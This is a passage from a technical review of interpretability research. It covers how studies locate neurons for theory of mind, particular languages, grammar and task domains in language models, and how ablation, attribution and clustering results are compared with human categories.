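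Tsvilodub and colleagues tried to improve the theory-of-mind localiser with more and better stimuli, using the 100 new stories per condition described earlier. They built eight localisers from four groups of stories, which concern false beliefs, communication, economic games and moral responsibility. Five of the localisers simply compare all the positive texts with all the negative ones. The other three use a conjunction, in which a unit's score is its lowest t over all pairs of a positive and a negative condition:

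score_j = min t_j(positive condition, negative condition).

A unit with t-values of 6, 5 and 0.5 scores only 0.5, because it barely responds to the difference in one comparison. This scoring should exclude units that track a peculiarity of one kind of story.

In 20 models, Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed the chosen units, up to 1% of the total, and compared this with zeroing the same number of control units, those whose t was closest to zero. Averaged over all models and localisers, zeroing the chosen units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25, which was 0.06 more than zeroing the control units did. If these figures are differences in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of analysis, a model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 64.5% without the chosen units and to about 66% without the control units, so zeroing the control units would cause most of the same drop.

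The small remaining effect came mainly from three of the eight localisers: the one for economic games and the two for false beliefs, though the effect was only marginal for the conjunction version of the latter. The conjunctions were not credibly better than the simple contrasts, and the units selected by conjunction were also less likely to differ again on held-out stories. When a unit must pass every comparison, its selection depends on its weakest one, which may be largely noise.

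Removing the units had a similar effect on pragmatics, the understanding of irony, hints and other indirect uses of language. Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that models use shared mechanisms for pragmatics and theory of mind. However, the results don't clearly separate social reasoning from language. General language tests did not get credibly worse, which seems to support their interpretation, but the effects on pragmatics and on general language did not credibly differ.

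Language itself may be hard to separate cleanly from other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the language units leaves a model unable to understand its input, and therefore unable to do any task given in words. But Han and colleagues found that removing neurons important for grammatical tasks hardly affected reasoning, which suggests that such a broad loss is not inevitable. They selected neurons by a different method, estimating each neuron's effect on the answer, and they used MLP neurons instead of residual-stream units.

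### Neurons for particular languages

Neurons for French or Vietnamese seem like an easier case, because languages clearly differ and it is easy to tell which one a model is writing in. Kojima and colleagues had already shown that overriding such neurons can control the output language. It is less clear whether the model uses them to understand the language.

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained two models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages. While a model worked on a Hindi question, for instance, they set its Hindi neurons to their mean activation on Hindi text, or to the 90th percentile. If these neurons helped the model understand Hindi, this might have improved its answers. In Llama 3.1, with neurons chosen by LAPE, using the mean changed accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from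 another from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On questions about a passage, the same intervention on the Chinese neurons cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%.

Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention blocks, which was apparently enough to learn the task.

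They suggest that the neurons are polysemantic, so overwriting them destroys information the task requires. That may be right, but a failure to improve is weak evidence about what the neurons normally do. The Hindi neurons were presumably already active on Hindi text, and fixing them at one value for every token removes any information carried by changes in their activation from token to token.

Mondal and colleagues also argue that zero is a poor way to switch neurons off. They report that zeroing made the models worse at predicting text but did not hurt task performance as much. Their results only partly support this. When they zeroed the LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1, the share of exactly correct answers to questions about a passage fell from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Zeroing neurons chosen by another method, which picked a largely different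 set, hardly changed the scores.

Rahmanisa and colleagues boosted the language neurons for 18 languages. Setting the neurons to their average or median level on text in the target language made answers in that language relatively more likely in over 90% of cases. This counts any increase, however small, so the model may have switched languages less often than that. Boosting the neurons for the language of the task changed accuracy on a test of general knowledge by an average of 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model. Boosting another language's neurons lowered accuracy on a test of what pronouns refer to by 3.4 to 7.2 points. Both results would make sense if the neurons mainly influence which language the model answers in.

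Selecting neurons by activation may find ones that matter little for a task. An alternative is to select them by their effect on the model's output. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) trace the model's output score back through the layers and assign each MLP neuron a share of it. For each language, they choose neurons whose shares are concentrated in a few large values in that language but not in the others. They then zero these neurons in LLaMA2-7B. The table gives percentage accuracy on one test of understanding per language.

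| Neurons zeroed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random (as many as the Chinese set) | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

These neurons clearly matter more to the model than those chosen by LAPE, since zeroing the same number of LAPE neurons never changed a score by more than 1.2 points. Le and Li describe these neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it. The Vietnamese set fits that description, since zeroing it lowered the score by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English. But zeroing the English set lowered the English score only slightly more, by 11.0 points, so the model seems to rely on both sets for English. Zeroing the Chinese set lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese score, and zeroing random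 neurons lowered the Chinese score more than zeroing the Chinese set did.

The tests all offer four answers, so guessing gives 25%, and the Chinese score could fall only slightly before reaching that level. This makes a double dissociation hard to demonstrate with this model. Selecting neurons by their effect also introduces a bias, because a neuron that contributes a lot to the output in one language may well do so because it contributes to everything. The evidence that language neurons influence the language of the output is therefore much better than the evidence that a model needs them to understand that language.

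### Why a successful ablation can support the wrong label

Suppose an experimenter avoids all these problems and finds that swapping the activations of the "deception neurons" makes the model much worse at recognising lies, while swapping those of a control set matched for size has no effect. The model evidently uses the neurons, but they may carry the broader category from the earlier example, statements that the speaker has a reason to distort. Removing that information would also make lies harder to recognise, so the result doesn't show which label fits better.

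To distinguish the labels, the experimenter needs tasks on which they disagree. These invented results show what that might look like:

| Task | "Deception" predicts harm | "Reason to distort" predicts harm | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising lies | Yes | Yes | 25 points |
| Recognising a biased but sincere witness | No | Yes | 22 points |
| Recognising a lie told for no reason | Yes | No | 3 points |
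| Solving arithmetic problems | No | No | 1 point |

The rows for lies and arithmetic fit the label "deception" perfectly, but the other two rows show that the label is wrong. An experimenter who tested only lies and arithmetic would probably publish it anyway. A double dissociation between deception and arithmetic wouldn't confirm the label, because nearly any property of social situations could produce one. The experimenter has to compare deception with tasks that are close to it.

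Tsvilodub and colleagues made one such comparison by testing some of their models on entity tracking, which means following what happens to objects in a text, such as which box an apple is in. Removing the theory-of-mind units found with two of the localisers harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind, while the effect on other tasks was less consistent. Many false-belief tasks are about an object that somebody moves while another person is away, so a model that loses track of objects will fail them even if it can still attribute beliefs. The label "entity-tracking units" therefore fits these results about as well as "theory-of-mind units". Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the two abilities share mechanisms.

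A property that merely accompanies the concept can mislead in the same way. If all the lies in a test occur in dialogue, removing neurons that help the model follow dialogue will lower the score. Swapping activations between well-chosen texts, such as a deceptive monologue and an honest one, can rule this out. Neurons that only distinguish dialogue from monologue have nearly the same values in both texts, so swapping them should change nothing. If the model's judgement of a monologue does change, dialogue is not the explanation, though any other difference between the two monologues could be.

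## Comparing human categories with groupings inside the model

Ablations can only be used to compare labels that somebody has already thought of. A more direct test derives the categories from the model. The experimenter takes many narrow kinds of text, such as white lies, false alibis, scam emails, flattery and honest testimony, and finds the neurons for each kind separately. The experimenter then groups the kinds that share many neurons, and only then compares the groups with the human categories.

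### How to compare two groupings

Each item needs its own positive and negative texts, which give it its own list of neurons. The experimenter then measures how much every two lists have in common, usually by their Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = (number of neurons on both lists) / (number of neurons on at least one list).

Two lists of 100 neurons that share 50 have a Jaccard overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. Other studies report the fraction of one list that also appears in the other, which is 0.5 here, so figures from different papers aren't always directly comparable.

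A clustering program uses the overlaps to group the items. Typically, each item starts as its own group, and the program keeps merging the two groups with the highest average overlap until it reaches the number of groups the experimenter chose.

The adjusted Rand index measures how well these groups match the human ones. It looks at pairs of items:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E),

where S is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. If people put P pairs together, the model puts Q together and there are T pairs in all, then E = PQ/T is the value of S to expect by chance, and M = (P + Q)/2 is its value when the groupings are identical. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

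Suppose that people divide six items into abc and def, while the model's neurons divide them into abd and cef. Each grouping puts six of the 15 possible pairs together, but only two pairs, ab and ef, are together in both. Chance alone would give an average of 6 × 6 / 15 = 2.4 shared pairs, so the index is (2 − 2.4) / (6 − 2.4) = −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The groupings agree on four of the six items (a, b, e and f), but this is the lowest agreement possible here. Of the ten ways to divide six items into two groups of three, one matches the human grouping exactly, and the other nine each agree with it on four items.

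### Tasks grouped by the neurons they need

Han and colleagues ran this test on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover language (choosing "are" after "the keys"), formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (whether an object floats) and social reasoning (how someone feels after losing a competition). Brain researchers associate each of these four domains with a different network in the human brain. Many of these particular tasks have not been tested in people, so their assignment to networks is partly a hypothesis.

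Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find out exactly how much a neuron matters, the researchers would have to give it its value from the other problem and see how the answer changes. Doing this separately for each of more than a million neurons would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

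score_i = (z_i − z′_i) × g_i,

where z_i is the neuron's activation on the original problem, z′_i its activation on the alternative, and g_i the slope, meaning how much the model's preference for the correct answer changes for each unit of activation. Suppose one neuron outputs 4 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table", with a slope of 0.2. Its score is 0.6. Another neuron goes from 9 to 1 but has a slope of zero. It distinguishes the plural from the singular without affecting the verb, so it scores zero, although an ordinary contrast would have ranked it first. The method assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation changes, which is only roughly true.

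For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. The Jaccard overlap between two tasks' lists averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Random lists of this length would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance. When a clustering program divided the tasks into four groups, the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

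The ablations mentioned earlier lowered scores by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains. In these ablations, the researchers took the neurons for one task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem while the model performed another task. The table shows the results by domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
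|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If all four domains were weighted equally, the average loss within a domain would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, because its ablation result was not statistically significant.

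Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, so they might share neurons for that reason alone. In one of two tests of this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks because its top answer tends to be the same for both problems in a pair. GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the materials don't produce the four groups in every model. However, GPT-2 also represents word meanings less well than the larger models do, and attribution scores for a task that a model can't perform may be mostly noise.

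In the other test, they grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The index was 0.39 when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings, 0.36 with averaged word vectors, 0.12 with word counts, and 0.04 with the input embeddings of one of the six models, all well below 0.78. They also estimated how much more two tasks from the same domain overlap than two tasks from different domains whose prompts are equally similar. The extra overlap was 0.38 standard deviations when they measured similarity by shared words and 0.14 when they used sentence embeddings. The meaning of the prompts therefore seems to account for a good part of the grouping, but not all of it.

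Prompt format is harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the problem. A neuron that responds only to the template has the same activation on both problems in a pair and scores zero, but neurons that help the model copy the style of answer from the examples could still appear on all seven lists. Format affected the lists of domain neurons in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), which studied models that divide their MLPs into many parts and use only a few at a time. Lists for the same subject matter overlapped by an average of 35% between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, and by more when the format was the same. But Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems in words and in symbols rely on much the same neurons, which is evidence against format as the main explanation,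 at least for arithmetic.

The result also depends on how long the lists are. Tasks from the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks from different domains when the lists contained the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much when they contained the top 5%. Some of this decline is inevitable, because longer lists overlap more regardless of their contents, but the decline also suggests that the four domains fit the most important neurons for each task much better than the rest.

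### Which rules of grammar belong together

Kryvosheieva and colleagues made a similar comparison within grammar. BLiMP sorts its 67 phenomena into 12 categories based on linguistic theory, but nobody had checked whether language models divide grammar the same way. Phenomena in the same category shared more units on average than phenomena in different categories, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.03) and came mainly from the three categories that concern agreement. On average, two phenomena shared 69% of their listed units if both concerned agreement between determiners and nouns ("these boys"), 40% if both concerned agreement between subjects and verbs, and 23% if both concerned words like "herself" that refer back to someone.

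By contrast, the phenomena that BLiMP groups under quantifiers shared hardly any units, and the same was true of those under irregular forms. The lists of units were reliable. When the researchers split each phenomenon's sentence pairs in half, the lists from the two halves shared between 63% and 95% of their units, compared with about 1% when the labels were assigned at random among grammatical sentences. The models evidently have stable units for each of these phenomena but don't have a common set for quantifiers.

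The figure for determiners and nouns is high partly because the two phenomena with the most overlap, 86%, test the same rule. They differ only in whether the ungrammatical sentence changes the noun or the determiner. As mentioned earlier, different kinds of agreement share more units with each other than with the rest of grammar, which is better evidence that agreement is a category in the models themselves.

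The pattern extends to other languages, though less clearly. In Gemma, about 10% of the agreement units for Russian were also agreement units for English, compared with only about 2% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, the more similar two languages are in grammar, the more units they share for subject-verb agreement. This agrees with how linguists classify languages, but closely related languages also have many similar words, which could explain some of the overlap.

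### When the measure decides the answer

Hanna and colleagues found less support for the human division between formal and functional language tasks. For each task, they used the smallest circuit that achieves at least 85% of the model's performance. These circuits are made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, not of neurons. The table gives the median performance of one task's circuit on a different task, where 1 would mean it does as well as the whole model.

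| | Two formal tasks | Two functional tasks | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap of the circuits | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Performance of one task's circuit on the other task | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Clustering by overlap did not reproduce the human division. Three formal tasks formed a group, but the next task to join it was a functional one about which year comes later. Another formal task, naming the category that roses belong to, joined three functional tasks about keeping track of people and objects. Clustering by performance put all five formal tasks in one group, separate from all the functional tasks. However, a typical circuit for one formal task achieved only about a tenth of the model's performance on another, so the formal tasks form a distinct group even though they are not very alike.

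Hanna and colleagues point out that overlap counts every connection equally, although a few may have most of the effect, whereas performance depends more on those few. They compare measuring performance to experiments in which people do two tasks at once. If people perform worse, the tasks probably use the same resources in the brain. Performance can also be misleading, because a circuit can do well by leaving out connections that would have worked against the right answer.

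Han and colleagues found language very distinct, with overlaps of 9.9% within the domain and 1.0% outside it, probably partly because of how many units each study included. Every circuit in the earlier study contained all the MLP blocks, so at that level of detail the MLPs couldn't distinguish one task from another. The circuits also varied in size, from 0.71% of the model's connections for matching subjects and verbs to 3.00% for coloured objects, so the overlap between these two couldn't have exceeded 0.24 even if the larger contained all of the smaller. When Han and colleagues lengthened their lists to 5% of the neurons, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them fell to 1.4, about the same as 0.15 to 0.11. Their models were also much larger, and they split reasoning into three domains, while Hanna and colleagues used one broad functional category.

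How well human categories match the model's groupings also depends on the layer. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) compared the 500 most active neurons for different academic subjects. In layer 5, nearly all subjects shared many neurons. In layers 15 and 25, similar subjects shared many neurons and dissimilar subjects shared few, but in layer 35 the groups became less distinct again. Because the neurons were chosen for activity rather than selectivity, the overlap in layer 5 may come from neurons that are active on everything. Still, an experimenter who looked only at that layer would conclude that the model doesn't group subjects at all.

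### A category that was really several

A human category can also be too broad. Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a relation between two things, such as a company and its chief executive, in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). For each of 12 relations, they compared questions about that relation with questions about the others in two Llama-2 models, and kept the 3,000 units with the highest average precision. (The units included the two branches of each neuron, counted separately, and the outputs of the MLP block.) Zeroing these units made the models worse at answering questions about the same relation, even when the questions named people or companies that weren't used to choose the units.

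In the smaller model, two random lists would share about 11 units. The lists for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053, perhaps largely because the questions were about many of the same people. The lists for a person's occupation and the position they play in a sport shared 297, though their questions had almost no people in common. These groupings make sense to a human reader, but Liu and colleagues found that zeroing the units for one relation did not always harm another relation with high overlap. Zeroing the units for a star's constellation did harm answers about a landmark's continent, and they suggest that both relations involve location. The effects on other relations mostly differed between the smaller and the larger model, so a grouping that holds in one may not hold in the other.

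Wording is a possible confound. Every question about chief executives was worded like "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", and the test questions followed the same pattern. A neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would have passed all these tests. Rewording the questions would show whether the units respond to the relation or to the phrase.

The relation between a product and the company that makes it gave only a moderate result in the original study. Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, attributed this to the category mixing different kinds of product. When they looked for neurons for cars and their makers alone, ablating those neurons had a much stronger effect. A weak contrast may therefore mean that the experimenter's category combines several of the model's, rather than that the model lacks neurons for the subject.

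Hirlimann and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary, and the result has another possible explanation. Questions about cars are more alike than questions about products in general, and similar questions tend to give stronger results whatever the model's categories are. Narrowing other relations by the same amount would test this. If the effect grows much more for products than for relations that are already coherent, the mixed category is the better explanation.

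### Python's names and Python's grammar

Wilam compared a set of 169 items with two human classification schemes. The items include grammatical elements of Python, such as "for", and built-in names, such as the function len. Python's documentation sorts the built-in names into classes, including functions, types, errors and warnings. Its grammar sorts the grammatical elements into classes such as statements, which carry out an action, and expressions, which produce a value.

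Wilam clustered the items by the neurons they share, with the number of groups set from 2 to 32, and scored each human category by purity, the share of a group's members that belong to the category. Small groups can inflate purity. If every item formed its own group, purity would be 1, although the adjusted Rand index would be 0. Wilam therefore compared each score with the scores from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels, which small groups would inflate just as much.

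The neurons matched the classes of names closely. Purity was 1 for both the 69 error classes and the 12 warning classes, 0.86 for the 43 functions and 0.73 for the 26 types. The clusters separated names from grammatical elements, but the only grammatical family they recovered was the four comprehensions. They did not separate statements from expressions or group the statements that contain other statements, such as loops and conditions. A simpler measure of each neuron's ordinary spread gave the same overall result.

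The error classes may share neurons because programmers usually write them after "raise" or "except". Subtracting the same name in a comment or a string would not remove the effect of that position. Clustering the untrained model's lists in the same way would show how much of the grouping comes from the prompts.

The highest overlaps between names and grammatical elements suggest that the model may also group them by what they do. The statement "del" and the function "delattr" both delete something, and their lists share 20% of their neurons, compared with 5% by chance. "Global" and "globals" share 9.4%. But the spellings in each pair are also similar, and subtracting the response to the word elsewhere may not remove all of its influence.

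### Discovering groups without labels

Researchers can also choose the units without using labels. In an early example, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's internal representations of words in context and compared the clusters with human schemes such as parts of speech. Some clusters matched a human category, while others combined meaning, grammar and word form in ways that none of the schemes did. Because these were clusters of words, the study shows how BERT arranges its vocabulary but doesn't identify neurons.

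Researchers now use sparse autoencoders for much of the work of finding groupings inside a model. Sparse autoencoders learn their components without anyone specifying what to look for, so they can find concepts that nobody has named. Wilam considers this their main advantage over contrasting labelled texts, and sees the two methods as complementary because researchers can find candidate concepts with an autoencoder and then test them with a contrast.

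A person or a language model still has to name each component, and can label it "deception" when it responds to a motive for distorting the truth. This mistake is just as easy to make as with a neuron found by contrasting labelled texts. The component therefore needs the same tests, including tests on honest texts by people who had something to gain from distorting the truth.

The researcher also decides what text to train the autoencoder on and how many components it can have. With few components, it may have to represent several kinds of dishonesty together, such as white lies and fraud, which it can separate if it has many. Shilov and colleagues found neuron groups without using a second network, but a person still wrote the description "promotes words that begin with a vowel" after looking at the results.

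### People also chose the items

The main objection to this approach is that even a grouping made without labels can only sort the items the experimenter chose. Suppose an experimenter picks white lies, scams and false alibis, and also recipes, weather reports and instruction manuals. Almost any method will separate the first three from the last three, giving an adjusted Rand index of 1. The result would be the same if the model's actual category were statements that the speaker has a reason to distort, or simply texts about people.

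Choosing the items doesn't guarantee a match, however. Linguists chose BLiMP's phenomena with their own categories in mind, and the categories for quantifiers and irregular forms still failed to match the model's groupings. Clear-cut items make a match more likely, so a failure on them is much stronger evidence against the category than a success is for it.

Success is more informative when the test includes borderline items. Adding advertising, flattery and lies told for no reason would show whether the model groups the texts by deception or by a reason to distort the truth. Han and colleagues' items are less demanding, since nine of their 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and many of those differ only in the operation, the number of terms or whether the numbers are written out. A harder set might include bargaining problems that require both arithmetic and an understanding of what the other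 person wants.

Another reply is to choose items by a rule instead of by judgement. Wilam started from every element of Python's grammar that appears as text and every name that Python provides, and excluded items only for technical reasons. But this rule affects the outcome too. Of the 169 items that remained, 143 are names and only 26 are grammatical elements, so most grammatical categories had few members and less chance of showing up. Repeating the clustering with equal numbers of both would test how much this matters. (The comprehensions show that a category of four can be recovered.)

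The choice of items affects the result least when they are a large random sample of passages from ordinary text. An experimenter could group the passages by the neurons they activate, ask people to sort them without seeing those groups, and calculate the index. But lies may be too rare in such a sample to form their own group. The experimenter would then have to add some, and again choose which kinds to include.
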